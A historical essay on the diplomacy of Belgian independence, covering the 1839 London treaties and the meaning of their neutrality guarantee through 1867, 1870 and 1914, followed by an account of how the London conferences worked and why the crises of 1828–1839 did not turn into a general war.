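William's refusal was costing him the Belgian payments, which at the rate set in 1831 would have come to about 68.6 million florins by the end of 1838. He made a commercial treaty with Britain in October 1837. In March 1838 his envoy in London asked Palmerston to reopen the conference and accepted the terms of 1831. *The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* argues that he mainly wanted the land in Limburg and Luxembourg, which he now hoped to recover by diplomacy. The debt probably mattered to him too.

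### The Belgians object to a treaty they had signed

The Belgians were outraged. Leopold argued that William could not claim terms he had rejected seven years earlier, and that the powers had to draw up new ones. Since the revolution, Belgian officials had been collecting taxes and running the police and courts in the districts concerned. The French government and public supported Leopold, who went to France to ask for help. Belgians also campaigned against Palmerston.

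Belgium's legal position was poor. It had signed and ratified the treaty of 1831. Fuehr records that in June 1832 its envoy told Palmerston that the treaty bound at least Britain and France, and called on them to carry it out. Six months later they did so at Antwerp, and Belgium gained the citadel. After that, it could hardly say that the treaty had lapsed when William asked for his part. The people of eastern Luxembourg and Limburg had a better complaint, since most of them had joined the revolution and nobody asked them in 1838 which state they wanted to live in.

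Palmerston insisted on the borders of 1831 unless both sides agreed to change them, but he was more flexible about money. He had unexpected help from Van de Weyer, the Belgian envoy, who ignored his government's instructions. The French then sent Émile Desages, an influential adviser on foreign policy, to London. After several meetings with Palmerston and the prime minister, Lord Melbourne, Desages concluded that France should accept what the conference had agreed.

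This left Leopold nothing to bargain with. In a last letter to Palmerston, he wrote that eight years had "strengthened the young plant", which the powers were now sacrificing to secondary considerations. He gave way after Palmerston replied that the land belonged to another state by treaty and that a Belgian refusal would endanger all of Europe.

### The terms of 19 April 1839

| | Treaty of November 1831 | Treaties of April 1839 |
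|---|---|---|
| Debt | Belgium pays 8.4 million florins a year, with arrears from November 1830 | Belgium pays 5 million florins a year from 1 January 1839, with no arrears |
| Limburg | The Dutch get Maastricht, everything east of the Meuse and some land in the north-west | The same |
| Luxembourg | The west goes to Belgium; William keeps the east, with the fortress | The same |
| Scheldt | The general river rules of 1815, with joint supervision below Antwerp | The same, with a fixed Dutch toll of 1.50 florins a ton |

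The Belgians' main gain was on the debt. The annual payment fell by about two-fifths, and William gave up all the arrears. (*The Establishment of an Independent Belgium* reports that Palmerston told Leopold the debt had fallen to a third of its original value, which does not match these figures.) The Belgians again asked to see the accounts of William's sinking fund, the Syndicat d'Amortissement. Palmerston refused to delay the treaty for this, partly because a new crisis was developing in the Near East.

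Palmerston also told Leopold that the Belgians had got everything they wanted on the Scheldt, although the settlement included a toll higher than the one florin a ton he had first suggested in 1832. Its details did protect Belgian trade. In the text printed in *Congress Treaty of Vienna, 1815*, a British collection of treaties with a commentary written during the First World War, ships paid 1.12 florins a ton on the way in and 0.38 on the way out. Dutch agents collected the money at Antwerp and Terneuzen, so nobody had a reason to stop or search a ship in the Dutch part of the estuary. Pilotage dues would be the same for ships of all nations, whereas the terms of 1831 had provided for equal dues only for Dutch and Belgian ships. William also accepted the joint supervision of the river that he had rejected in 1831.

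The territorial clauses had hardly changed in seven and a half years. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg lost about two-thirds of its land and half its people to Belgium. William compensated the German Confederation by bringing most of his new land in Limburg into it in September 1839, making the district both a Dutch province and German federal territory. The treaty gave people in both countries two years to sell their property and move without special taxes, forbade reprisals for political conduct, and kept Belgian court judgments valid in the districts Belgium handed back. Each side had fifteen days after ratification to withdraw its troops and officials.

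### How the three treaties fitted together

What diplomats later called the Quintuple Treaty was really three treaties, all signed in London on the same day.

In the treaty between the Netherlands and Belgium, the two countries accepted the twenty-four revised articles as obligations to each other. In a second treaty, between the five powers and the Netherlands, William promised to conclude that agreement with Leopold and acknowledged that the union of 1815 was over. The five powers signed the third treaty with Belgium. They attached the same articles to both of their treaties and guaranteed them in each. The German Confederation added an act accepting the changes in Luxembourg.

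William had refused for years to treat with Leopold as an equal, and the conference had learned in 1831 that it could not sign for him. Under the new arrangement, he owed both Belgium and the five powers a duty to keep the peace. Neither Belgium nor the Netherlands could change its terms with the other without affecting something the great powers had guaranteed.

The treaty with Belgium also cancelled the treaty of November 1831, and with it the reservations that Austria and Russia had attached to their ratifications in 1832. According to UK Parliament's *Treaty between Great Britain, Austria, France, Prussia, and Russia*, all six parties completed ratification on 8 June 1839, about seven weeks after signing. The last ratification of the 1831 treaty, in 1832, had taken nearly six months.

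Fuehr describes the attached articles as identical to those of October 1831, but the clauses on the debt and the Scheldt had changed. He also counts the rulers of Belgium and the Netherlands among the guarantors, although only the five great powers gave the guarantee.

### What the guarantee covered

Article 7 of the treaty sets out Belgium's own duty: it would be "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State" and had to observe that neutrality towards all others. Many people have mistaken this article for the guarantee. The introduction to the treaty in *Primary Documents*, an online collection on the First World War, names it as the clause that bound Britain to guard Belgian neutrality.

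The powers made their promise in the treaties to which they attached the articles. In article 2 of the treaty with the Netherlands, the five rulers declared that the articles had the same force as if they were part of the treaty, and were "thus placed under the guarantee of their said Majesties". The promise covered all twenty-four articles, from neutrality to the pensions of retired officials. Both countries could appeal to it, the Netherlands over its border or its toll and Belgium over its independence.

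The texts of January and June 1831 had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality by name. The envoys dropped that wording later in the year in favour of a general guarantee of the whole settlement, and they did not restore it in 1839.

The treaties did not define what a guarantor had to do. Each of the five powers had at least to respect the settlement. The treaties left open whether a guarantor also had to fight for the settlement, who decided that someone had broken it, and whether help required Belgium's consent. The last point was still in dispute in 1906, when the British military attaché in Brussels suggested that a guarantor could send troops uninvited to forestall an invasion. The Belgian government replied that foreign troops could enter only with its consent.

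Belgium's obligations were almost as vague. The final version omitted two earlier provisions, a ban on disturbing other states' peace and a right of self-defence. Belgian governments nevertheless kept an army and treated self-defence as part of their duty. Everyone agreed that a neutral state could not start a war or promise to fight for another state, but lawyers disagreed about whether it could accept another state's promise to fight for it. *The Neutralization of States* (Littell, 1920) lists five authorities who ruled out any defensive alliance, and others, including the Belgian scholar Nys, who allowed one that put no obligation on the neutral state.

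Even trade raised the issue in 1841 and 1842, when France and Belgium discussed a customs union. Britain protested and asked Prussia, Austria and Russia to join it in opposing the union as a threat to the European balance of power. The talks failed, partly because the Belgians would not accept French customs officers in their towns. Metternich suspected that Leopold had never meant to go through with the union and was trying to please his father-in-law, Louis Philippe.

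### Luxembourg in 1867: did each guarantor have to act alone?

The treaties of 1839 also did not specify whether each guarantor had to act alone if the others refused. The question hardly mattered while the five powers agreed, but it became important once a guarantor was the likely invader. British ministers gave their answer in 1867, during a dispute about Luxembourg.

The German Confederation had broken up the year before, but a Prussian garrison remained in the fortress of Luxembourg. Napoleon III of France tried to buy the Grand Duchy from the Dutch king. Prussia objected, the sale fell through, and France then insisted that the garrison leave. Prussia agreed to withdraw it if the European powers guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality.

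The powers met in London in May. Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, proposed that they promise only to respect Luxembourg's neutrality. The Prussian envoy, Bernstorff, wanted more, and the powers agreed on a "collective guarantee". Stanley later told the House of Commons, in a speech printed in Hansard, that he had never felt such doubt and anxiety about any public question. He was certain that the conference would have failed if he had refused, and that the French and Prussian armies would then have been face to face.

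The British government said almost at once that it had promised very little. The Spectator reported on 18 May that Lord Derby, the prime minister and Stanley's father, had told the Lords that a collective guarantee gave Britain no "special and separate duty" to enforce it. The paper also quoted, with some scepticism, Stanley's statement that the signatories could be called on to act together, but that none could be called on "to act singly or separately".

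This made the guarantee useless against France and Prussia, the two states likely to invade Luxembourg, because both were guarantors. If either attacked, the guarantors could no longer act together, and the rest would have no duty to act. Lord Houghton put this objection to Derby on 4 July, quoting an Oxford professor of international law who had said that help would be due only when it was impossible.

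Derby's reply, also in Hansard, is the fullest official statement of the British view. He said that a several guarantee required each party to do its utmost individually, while a collective one allowed any party to go to war over a breach but required none to. His example was the Ottoman Empire, which seven powers guaranteed "in common" in March 1856. A fortnight later, Britain, France and Austria signed another treaty guaranteeing it "jointly and severally", which they would not have needed if the first had already bound each of them separately.

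Derby was less convincing when he classed the Belgian guarantee as several, or binding on each power individually. The treaties of 1839 contain neither "severally" nor "collectively". When Britain and France agreed in October 1832 to act against the Dutch, their convention, quoted by Fuehr, described the 1831 guarantee as given "jointly" by all five powers. They still acted without the other three. Derby mentioned that Austria, Prussia and Russia had refused to use force then, but he did not seem to notice that this weakened his argument, since they had declined to perform what he called an individual obligation and had suffered no consequences.

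Prussia did not think it was asking for a weaker guarantee for Luxembourg than Belgium had. The conference minutes recorded Bernstorff's hope that Luxembourg would get "the same guarantee" as Belgium, and Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, had asked for the same thing before the conference met. Derby had just read those minutes to the House when he asked why Prussia would have changed the wording if it did not want something weaker.

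Lord Russell, a former prime minister, warned that people in Prussia were saying it was no use signing a treaty with England. The Spectator noticed that by July Derby was speaking only of Britain's technical duty and did not deny that it might have a moral one. Littell later rejected the distinction. He thought a collective guarantee was meant to be the stronger kind, and that a bare promise to respect Luxembourg would have been almost pointless from Britain, whose troops could hardly get there.

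Stanley mentioned another limit, which applied to every British guarantee. Parliament could refuse to fund a war, so the House of Commons would ultimately decide whether Britain went to war, whatever a treaty promised.

### Gladstone's two treaties of 1870

Three years later France and Prussia did go to war. Bismarck published details of earlier talks with Napoleon III about letting France annex Belgium. He did this to turn British opinion against France, but it also showed that two of the guarantors had considered destroying the state they had guaranteed.

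William Gladstone's government signed a treaty with Prussia on 9 August 1870 and a matching one with France two days later. In the Prussian treaty, printed in The Gazette, Prussia declared that it would respect Belgian neutrality for as long as France did. If French armies entered Belgium, Britain would use its army and navy to defend the country alongside Prussia. France got the same promise against a Prussian invasion. Britain would take no part in the war outside Belgium. The treaties would last until twelve months after the peace, and Belgium's neutrality would then rest on the treaty of 1839 as before.

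These terms supplied most of what the 1839 guarantee had lacked. Each belligerent knew what would bring Britain into the war, where it would fight and on whose side. The small size of Britain's army also mattered less if it would be helping a large one. If both sides had invaded, Britain might still have had to fight both, a possibility Derby had joked about in 1867 as a triangular duel.

The need for new treaties suggests that Gladstone's government did not trust the old guarantee to keep the armies out. Yet it did not treat the guarantee as void. In the preamble to The London Gazette's *Treaty between Her Majesty and the Emperor of the French*, the two rulers called their agreement "subsidiary and accessory" to the treaty of 1839 and said that it did not impair or invalidate that treaty. Neither army invaded Belgium, which Littell thought little short of miraculous.

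### August 1914

By 1914 France and Russia were allies, and Germany had taken Prussia's place among the guarantors. On 31 July Britain asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality, much as it had in 1870. France agreed, but Germany would not commit itself.

German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August, saying they were protecting railways under German control. That evening the German minister in Brussels gave the Belgian government twelve hours to agree to let an army through. Germany offered to pay for any damage, leave after the war and guarantee Belgium's independence and possessions, which it was already bound to do. The Belgians refused. They also put off accepting a French offer of help, because nobody had yet invaded them. On the morning of 4 August German soldiers crossed the border, and that evening Belgium appealed to Britain, France and Russia as its guarantors.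 Britain declared war on Germany the same day.

France and Russia were already at war with Germany, and Austria-Hungary was Germany's ally. Britain was the only one of the five guarantors whose decision the guarantee could still affect.

Historians disagree about how much the guarantee influenced Britain's decision to go to war in 1914. Christopher Clark points out that on 29 July the British cabinet concluded that the treaty did not oblige Britain to oppose a German invasion of Belgium by force. He puts more weight on Britain's fear that Germany would dominate western Europe if it defeated France. Few historians now regard the invasion of Belgium as Britain's real motive. Isabel Hull, who has written on international law in the war, thinks this view underrates Belgium and notes that specialists in German history tend not to share it. The invasion certainly made it easier for ministers who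 disliked war to stay in the government, and for the government to explain its decision to the public.

Germany invaded neutral Belgium and Luxembourg within three days. Britain had guaranteed both but did not go to war over Luxembourg. British ministers explained the difference in the terms of 1867, telling the French that Britain had to uphold Belgian neutrality even without the other guarantors but could act on Luxembourg only with them. Belgium also had a coast opposite England, while Luxembourg was far inland. The legal argument and the strategic interest both gave Britain more reason to defend Belgium, so the comparison cannot settle which mattered more. Littell suspected that Britain preferred the Belgian treaty because its obligations and interests coincided there.

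### The German argument that the treaty no longer bound

The German government at first defended the invasion as a necessity and did not claim that the treaty had expired. On 4 August the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, told the German parliament that the invasion was "a breach of international law" and that Germany would try to make good the wrong once it had reached its military aims. He argued that Germany, unlike France, could not wait. The foreign secretary, Jagow, told the Belgian minister in Berlin that Germany had nothing to reproach Belgium with.

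Germany's advocates later looked for a better legal case. Fuehr, writing for American readers in 1915, stressed that the powers had forced neutrality on the Belgians for their own purposes. He cited a Belgian protest of 1831, French and Belgian lawyers, and even *The Times*, which in October 1914 called neutrality a fatal gift. He also quoted a Belgian general who in 1912 had urged his government to ask the powers for a conference to abolish Belgian neutrality.

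Much of this history is correct. The Belgian Congress had opposed neutrality, as Leopold admitted to Queen Victoria in 1856, though he added that it was in the country's real interest. A state that signs a treaty under pressure may later have grounds to complain about it, but the states that applied the pressure do not. Prussia had helped to impose the arrangement, so it could not use Belgium's reluctance as an excuse for breaking its own promise. The general's pamphlet does not support Germany's case either, since a conference to abolish neutrality would have been unnecessary if the treaty had already lapsed.

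Another argument was that Gladstone's treaties had replaced the guarantee of 1839 and then expired. Littell rejects this, and he is plainly right, because the text of the treaties includes an article, signed by Prussia, that returned Belgium to the treaty of 1839 once the war ended.

The Germans relied most on papers they found in Brussels after capturing the city. The papers recorded talks in 1906 between the British military attaché and the chief of the Belgian general staff about how about 100,000 British troops might land in France and move into Belgium if Germany attacked. The two men also discussed railway timetables, interpreters and maps. Germany published the papers in October 1914 as proof that Belgium had already abandoned its neutrality.

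This cannot justify the invasion, because the Germans found the papers only after they had invaded. A note on one of them recorded that the British would enter Belgium only after Germany had violated its neutrality, and the attaché had said that the talks did not bind his government. But the Belgians had not held similar talks with Germany about a British or French attack. The commentary in *Congress Treaty of Vienna, 1815* concedes this but argues that Belgium had reason to fear only Germany, which would have misused anything it learned. That was a sensible military judgment, and the German invasion in 1914 confirmed it, but it was hard to reconcile with the idea of a neutral that treated all its guarantors alike.

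### Seventy-five years with one serious test

Between 1839 and 1914, no great power sent an army into Belgium in breach of the treaties, but for most of that time none had a pressing reason to. The guarantee was likely to come under strain only when France fought Prussia or Germany, which happened once in that period, in 1870. Britain told both sides then that it would join the war in Belgium against whichever of them invaded it. The guarantee held, but because an extra treaty and an explicit threat supported it, this is not much evidence that the original promise was effective on its own.

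Cracow shows how easily such a guarantee could fail without a strong state willing to enforce it. In 1815 Austria, Prussia and Russia made the city a free and neutral republic under their protection, in a treaty that became part of the general settlement of the Congress of Vienna. In 1846 they agreed to end its independence, and Austria annexed it. Britain and France only protested. Cracow lay among the three states that wanted to end its independence, and no British interest depended on it. Belgium had the backing of Britain, which had cared about the Belgian coast long before 1839. Russia and Austria were equally bound by the guarantee but never showed much interest in defending Belgian neutrality.

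The treaty probably still made some difference for Belgium. It gave Britain a recognised right to ask France and Prussia in 1870, and France and Germany in 1914, what they intended, and it made an evasive answer informative. It also meant that an invader would be breaking its own written promise, which is why Bethmann Hollweg felt he had to admit a wrong in public. None of this was enough to deter the German government in 1914, which thought it would lose the war unless it marched through Belgium.

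Belgium gave up permanent neutrality after the First World War, but its transit rights under the treaty of 1839 lasted longer. In 2005 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ruled that article 12 still entitled Belgium to use and modernise a railway across Dutch Limburg to Germany.

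## How the conferences worked without a secretariat

The envoys met at the Foreign Office in London, with the British foreign secretary in the chair. The conferences had no staff of their own. Most of the members already lived in the city and used their own embassies' secretaries and couriers, and the Foreign Office kept a file of the papers. The method came from the ambassadors' meetings in Paris after 1815, but the London host was a minister who could draw on his department for support.

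### Protocols and their numbers

A protocol served as both the minutes of a sitting and the text of its decision. The envoys gave it a number and a date, listed the powers present in French alphabetical order, recorded what they had read and resolved, and signed. By late December 1830 Austria and Russia each had two envoys at the conference, so seven men signed for the five powers.

The envoys often put the substance of a protocol in an annex. Protocol 10 of 18 January 1831, printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, consists of two short resolutions, and its substance is in the two attached letters of instruction. The envoys also used annexes to receive complaints without acting on them. When the Dutch objected that tolls and searches on the Scheldt were domestic matters of their kingdom, the envoys attached the declaration to a later protocol. According to the Belgian Chamber of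 Representatives, they filed another Dutch protest with the conference's notes.

Writers disagree about how many protocols there were on Belgium. Fuehr quotes the historian Boulger, who counted sixty-three. The Foreign Office file *Conferences in London. Protocols 1-26*, in the National Archives, covers only November 1830 to June 1831, and The Spectator's *News of the Week* for 27 October 1832 discussed a seventieth protocol, dated 1 October. Boulger must have left some out or stopped earlier in 1832. Seventy is a minimum, because the powers took up Belgium again in 1838.

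The Belgian conference averaged about three protocols a month, but the pace was very uneven. Numbers 9 to 19 all date from six weeks in January and February 1831, and nearly four weeks then passed before number 20. The numbers are not a reliable guide to the Greek meetings either. The three powers had been signing protocols on Greece since 1827, but the protocol of 3 February 1830 is headed "No 1" in the text reproduced by SigmaLive.

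The conferences had no common rule on publication. In July 1831, according to Hansard, Palmerston refused to show the House of Commons the whole series of protocols, but he did lay before it the April protocol on the fortresses and a French note about it. By then a Paris newspaper had published the envoys' February statement of principle. The British parliament received a large collection of the Belgian papers in 1833, and the House of Commons also printed the Greek protocol of February 1830, which King's Collections reproduces. Talleyrand complained that the Belgians published their conversations with diplomats, more or less accurately, and that the conference then lost a good deal of time explaining what everyone had meant.

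### One sitting: 20 January 1831

On 20 January 1831 the envoys agreed on Belgium's borders and neutrality. They had prepared much of the agreement beforehand, and Palmerston seems to have already chosen the border. According to a later summary by the Belgian politician Nothomb, Palmerston had instructed Ponsonby that Holland should have its territory of 1790 and Belgium the rest, except Luxembourg. The envoys adopted the same division in protocol 11.

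The envoys began with a letter of 17 January, in which the Belgians reported that their troops around Maastricht had orders to withdraw. They accepted this, and their commissioners' explanations, as proof that the fortress would have free communications. They added that they could not doubt that King William had also done his part. They had no inspectors to send, so they took both sides at their word and went on to the main business.

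The envoys agreed on four articles about land, rivers and the exchange of enclaves. They then discussed neutrality and the powers' promise to seek no gains for themselves, and planned to turn the finished text into a treaty that every court in Europe could join. According to Talleyrand, the Prussian envoy accepted the last article, on extending neutrality to neighbouring countries, only in vaguer wording. The protocol omits the hours of argument, and in it the envoys describe themselves as unanimous.

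Talleyrand sent the text to Paris the next day. He and Palmerston had agreed to keep it from Brussels for a few days while the conference finished some related points. On 27 January the envoys added the articles on debt and trade and let their commissioners choose the best moment to hand these over.

The Belgian Congress heard about the sitting of 20 January on 29 January. According to an editor's note in the papers of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, Ponsonby sent the Belgian diplomatic committee only the first six articles because the French envoy, Talleyrand, had signed *ad referendum*, meaning subject to his government's approval. But Talleyrand's printed signature carries no such condition, and he described the result to Paris as a triumph. Either he made the reservation separately or his government claimed it afterwards. In its decree of protest of 1 February, printed by the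 Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the Congress could cite only "the extract" of the decision on Belgium's borders.

### The host, the drafters and the drawing rooms

Without a secretary, the conference received and sent letters through Palmerston. William's ambassadors sent him their terms of separation and asked him to pass them on. On 18 February 1831, he sent the Dutch a copy of that day's protocol with a letter written at the conference's request. The letter, which the Belgian Chamber of Representatives printed, explained that the article on free navigation covered only rivers the two countries shared. The signed article referred to rivers crossing Dutch and Belgian territory, which could have been read to include rivers within one country alone.

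Britain saw most papers first and usually wrote the reply, which gave it some influence over timing and wording. But Palmerston could not issue orders in the conference's name on his own, because the important instructions to Brussels carried all seven signatures.

Whoever was good at drafting did it, and Matuszewic, the second Russian envoy, was very good. According to *The Greville Memoirs*, he had come to London for the Greek negotiations, and his government recalled him when they were over. Palmerston and some of the others asked the tsar to let him stay because he was so useful in drawing up the minutes. Without a secretary, the conference thus relied on a man who took orders from one of the five governments at the table. By October 1832 Palmerston was blaming him for all the difficulties over Belgium and calling him insolent, obstinate and astute at finding objections. Greville heard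 this from Lady Cowper, who later married Palmerston, so it is gossip from a well-placed source.

Using the same people for both conferences also had advantages. Palmerston, Talleyrand, Lieven and Matuszewic dealt with Greece and Belgium during the same months and could carry ideas from one to the other. For example, Palmerston took his rule against candidates from the five ruling families from the Greek protocol of 1829, which Lieven had signed.

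Much of the persuasion happened outside the sittings. Three days before the sitting of 20 January, Talleyrand spent a long time with Grey going through possible kings for Belgium. Grey thought the Bavarian prince too young and the Neapolitan too closely related to Louis Philippe. Talleyrand also spent many evenings at the house of Lord Holland, a member of the cabinet. Greville writes that Talleyrand usually came at ten or eleven and stayed as long as they would let him.

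Women who held no office also took part in these exchanges. Lieven's wife was a close friend of Grey and supported the Prince of Orange, which Talleyrand counted among his obstacles. When Matuszewic was annoying Palmerston, Lady Cowper wrote about it to Lieven's wife, who answered that Matuszewic and her husband agreed perfectly. These contacts were quick and let governments test an idea before anyone had to defend it formally, but they left few records for an absent government to check.

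### Agents in Brussels

The conference's commissioners in Brussels, Ponsonby and Bresson, were the closest thing it had to field staff. They delivered certified copies of protocols, asked whether Belgian envoys had sufficient powers, passed on complaints and reported what they heard.

The commissioners were less reliable as inspectors. On 17 February, four weeks after accepting that Maastricht was open, the envoys still did not know whether it was, and they complained that the commissioners had not made clear whether anyone had checked with the Dutch commandant. They told Ponsonby to go to the fortress himself or send a Mr Abercromby. If the roads to North Brabant and Aachen were not completely free, he was to send the courier straight back and tell the Belgians that the measures threatened in January would follow without further warning.

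Both commissioners also served their own governments. On 17 January Bresson privately warned his ambassador, Talleyrand, that Ponsonby was about to send Palmerston a damaging report. Ponsonby had heard that the French war ministry had advised the Belgians to stock their citadels for a siege. Bresson did not know whether this was true, but he wanted Talleyrand to have an answer ready.

Earlier that month Bresson had shown leading members of the Congress a letter in which Sébastiani, the French foreign minister, approved of Otto of Bavaria as king. The letter soon appeared on posters in the streets of Brussels. Talleyrand, who represented France in London, learned about it from the other ambassadors there. He wrote to Louis Philippe's sister that the affair had taken away the credibility he needed. The Belgians could hardly tell whether Bresson was speaking for France or for all five powers.

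### Slow post and independent envoys

The envoys signed what they thought their governments could be persuaded to accept, because the conference would have stopped if they had referred every change of wording home. Paris was one of the nearer capitals, yet on 17 January 1831 Talleyrand was working from a letter that Sébastiani had written on the 14th. An exchange of letters with St Petersburg took weeks.

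Distance was sometimes an excuse as well. The commissioners gave the Belgians the protocol of 20 December only on the 31st, with a note asking them to make allowance for time and space. But in the same note, printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, they described a decision the envoys had taken on 27 December, so news could evidently get from London to Brussels in four days.

Governments at home struggled to follow the negotiations. In January 1831, after somebody in Paris wrote to Talleyrand that a protocol was biased when no such protocol existed, he asked that Paris read his dispatches more carefully and stop confusing proposals with decisions.

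The envoys' independence made agreement possible, but a government could always disown what its envoy had agreed. The tsar's objections to the treaty his envoys had signed in November 1831 delayed its ratification for months. France also weakened the conference by disputing its statement of February 1831. In a letter to Talleyrand on 1 March, the French foreign minister wrote that the conference was less competent, and less well informed, on questions of private interest than on European ones. This gave William's ambassadors a French statement to use against the five powers' authority. They got hold of the sentence and later quoted it to the conference, as papers of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives show.

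### Unanimity, and what happened without it

To settle a question, the envoys needed every member's agreement or a way to bypass the member who objected. The three powers on the Greek conference allowed majority decisions only by the commissioners marking the frontier, whose job was supposed to be technical.

The envoys found several ways to continue when they disagreed. When Talleyrand refused to sign the rule on ruling families, the other four signed without him. In March 1831 he presented his government's objections to the February statement. According to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the envoys attached these to protocol 20 as annex A and the other four courts' reply as annex B, and Talleyrand then signed along with everyone else. This put the disagreement on record and allowed the conference to continue. In April the other four dealt with the fortresses in a separate protocol.

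The members could work around an objection much more easily than a departure. In early January, Talleyrand proposed going ahead without Russia's agreement, because its envoys had orders to accept only a king from William's family. He argued that Belgium would be a kingdom once four great powers recognised it, and that the fifth could follow later. But after the Bresson affair, his colleagues told him several times that if he left London, they would take it as the signal for a rupture.

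These methods failed when the question was whether to use force. Any member could block action by the conference but could not use it to stop others from acting outside it. On 1 October 1832 the envoys of Austria, Prussia and Russia asked for time to consult Berlin again, arguing that coercing the Dutch would work better if all five powers did it together. Palmerston refused, and the French envoy supported him. The Spectator remarked that the protocol showed how little most of the conference wanted to carry out its own resolutions. Three weeks later Britain and France agreed between themselves to expel the Dutch from Antwerp, and Russia withdrew its envoys.

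Britain and France stayed in the Greek conference even after Russia, its third member, went to war. In *The Conduct of Conduct*, McMillan (2007) explains this as part of a wider pattern after 1815, in which governments often joined an activity they feared in order to keep some control over the power behind it. In April 1828 the French foreign minister told the British that there was little hope of controlling Russia's intervention without associating with it to some extent.

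McMillan admits that such attempts failed all the time. They also restricted those who made them. When Metternich blamed Britain for keeping the Ottomans at a distance, Wellington replied that the treaty of 1827 had left it "bound hand and foot". Britain could approach the Ottomans only together with France and Russia, and Russia was at war with them.

### Who was heard

| Party | How it reached the conference | What it signed |
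|---|---|---|
| William I | Ambassadors in London, who sent notes and attended some sittings | The protocol of 18 February 1831 and the treaties of 1839 |
| The Belgians | Commissioners in Brussels, then their own envoys in London | The treaties of 1831 and 1839 |
| The Greeks | Talks at Poros and letters from Capodistrias | None of the main decisions |
| The Porte | The three powers' ambassadors in Constantinople | The frontier settlement of 1832 |

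William had the best access of the four. The protocol of 18 February 1831 lists the Netherlands among the powers present, between Great Britain and Prussia, and his two ambassadors signed it with the others. But they had come to accept a finished text, and the next day the five powers met without them to issue their statement on the rights of Europe. In July a member of the House of Lords said that ministers had sacrificed the Dutch king (Hansard, *HL Deb 28 July 1831 vol 5 cc461-4*). He recalled that others had earlier called him disorderly for asking whether the king was a party to the negotiations.

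The Belgians gained direct access to the conference only gradually. On 6 January 1831 their envoys in London, Van de Weyer and Vilain XIIII, reported that the conference had still not dealt with them directly. According to their letter, printed by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, Palmerston explained that the conference wanted to decide about the Scheldt first, though this was among the questions on which the Belgians most wanted to be heard. When the conference disliked what the Belgians wrote, as with their note of 3 January, it sent the paper back. Some members of the Belgian Congress wanted to return protocol 9 in the same way. By July, however, Lebeau, the Belgian foreign minister, could write directly to the conference to accept the Eighteen Articles.

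The Greeks and the Porte dealt mainly with ambassadors far from London, so their case reached the conference second-hand.

Keeping the parties out of most sittings made it easier for the powers to agree among themselves. But much of the real bargaining then began after the envoys had signed, when William or the Belgians refused the text. A fuller hearing might have caught some practical mistakes, such as the trade clauses that William's ambassadors first saw in the finished Twenty-Four Articles, though it would probably not have produced a border that both sides liked.

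### The Rhine commission

The settlement of 1815 had also created a standing body, the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine. It first met at Mainz in 1816, with a member for each state on the river, including France, Prussia and the Netherlands. Its rules provided for regular sessions, and for a chief inspector and deputies who would keep working between sessions.

The Rhine commission was permanent, but it could not bind a state without that state's consent, and its members' dispute over Dutch tolls at the river's mouths delayed its work for years. The member states signed a full navigation convention only on 31 March 1831. The London conference on Belgium, working under the threat of war, produced two sets of terms in its first eight months, although neither satisfied both sides.

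The commission's advantage came once the rules existed, because someone had to deal with daily tolls, silting channels, and quarrels between skippers and customs officers. De Graaf notes that professional cooperation on the Rhine continued even during the First World War. According to *The Revolutions That Consolidated Empire*, European governments also tried joint river management on the Danube and later exported it to the Congo.

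The envoys in London could settle a border or a share of the debt in a few long sittings and then go home, but a river needed continuing management. In October 1831 they proposed leaving that work on the Scheldt to joint Dutch and Belgian commissioners.

Two of the conferences' other tasks, supervising an armistice and collecting reliable geographical information, needed people who stayed in place. An officer living at Maastricht could have told the Belgian conference in January what it was still asking in mid-February. Nobody had the job of checking the defective map on which the Greek conference drew its frontier in 1830.

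## Why the crises did not become a general war

On seven occasions between 1828 and 1839, two or more of the five powers could have fought each other over Greece or Belgium. The risk was probably greatest in August 1831 and at the end of 1832, and slight in the winter of 1838–39.

| Moment | Who might have fought | What stopped it | What the conference contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1828: Russia attacks the Ottoman Empire | Britain or France against Russia | Neither would fight for the sultan, and Russia kept its aims limited | It kept all three powers working on one settlement for Greece |
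| August–September 1829: a Russian army nears Constantinople | Britain and France against Russia | Russia preferred a weak sultan to a partition, and disease had thinned its army | Nothing at the time; in February 1830 Russia told the conference that its peace treaty gave it no special rights over Greece |
| Autumn 1830: William asks for troops | Prussia, perhaps with Russia, against France | French threats, Prussian reluctance and Britain's refusal to take part | An armistice, after Prussia had already turned William down |
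| January–February 1831: France asks for land, and the Belgians elect a French prince | Britain, perhaps with the Eastern courts, against France | Britain was ready to fight, and Louis Philippe was not | A written promise of no gains, and the exclusion of the candidate France feared |
| August–September 1831: a French army enters Belgium | The other four powers against France | British threats and French promises to leave | An agreed task for the army, and so a test of when it had finished |
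| November–December 1832: the siege of Antwerp | Prussia against Britain and France | Prussia would not fight two powers alone, and the French stayed near Antwerp | Little directly, since its members had split; but Prussia had ratified a treaty that put Antwerp in Belgium |
| Winter 1838–39: Belgium refuses to hand over land | France against Prussia and the German Confederation | France decided not to back Belgium | The terms of 1831 as a starting point, with a smaller Belgian debt |

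The last column gives only limited support to the view that the Concert prevented a general war. In 1829 and in the autumn of 1830, the government most likely to start a war had decided against it before the envoys took up the matter.

The peace also lasted much longer than the conferences, so something else must explain much of it. *Territory and Commitment* (Slantchev 2005) cites a count in which the great powers fought each other twenty times between 1715 and 1814, but only once in the next half-century, in the Crimean War of 1853–56.

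### Powers that were easy to deter

Rendall wrote his article in reply to John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist who holds that great powers expand whenever they are strong enough. Rendall agrees that opponents held back Russia, Prussia and France in these years, but he thinks it took little to restrain them because most of the governments were content with what they had.

France was the exception. It disliked the settlement of 1815 and mostly respected it because it expected to lose a war.

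Prussia is a more mixed case. Rendall concludes that weakness was enough to explain its restraint in 1830, but that it would probably have held back anyway. Its army was not professional and was better suited to defence than attack. Bernstorff, the foreign minister, thought war would ruin the economy even if the military odds improved. In January 1832 Bresson, by then France's representative in Berlin, told Talleyrand that the tsar would never talk the Prussian cabinet into hostile measures, because it valued the status quo too much. Ancillon, Bernstorff's successor, told a Russian official the next year that Prussia could not risk fighting France unless the war became a national cause.

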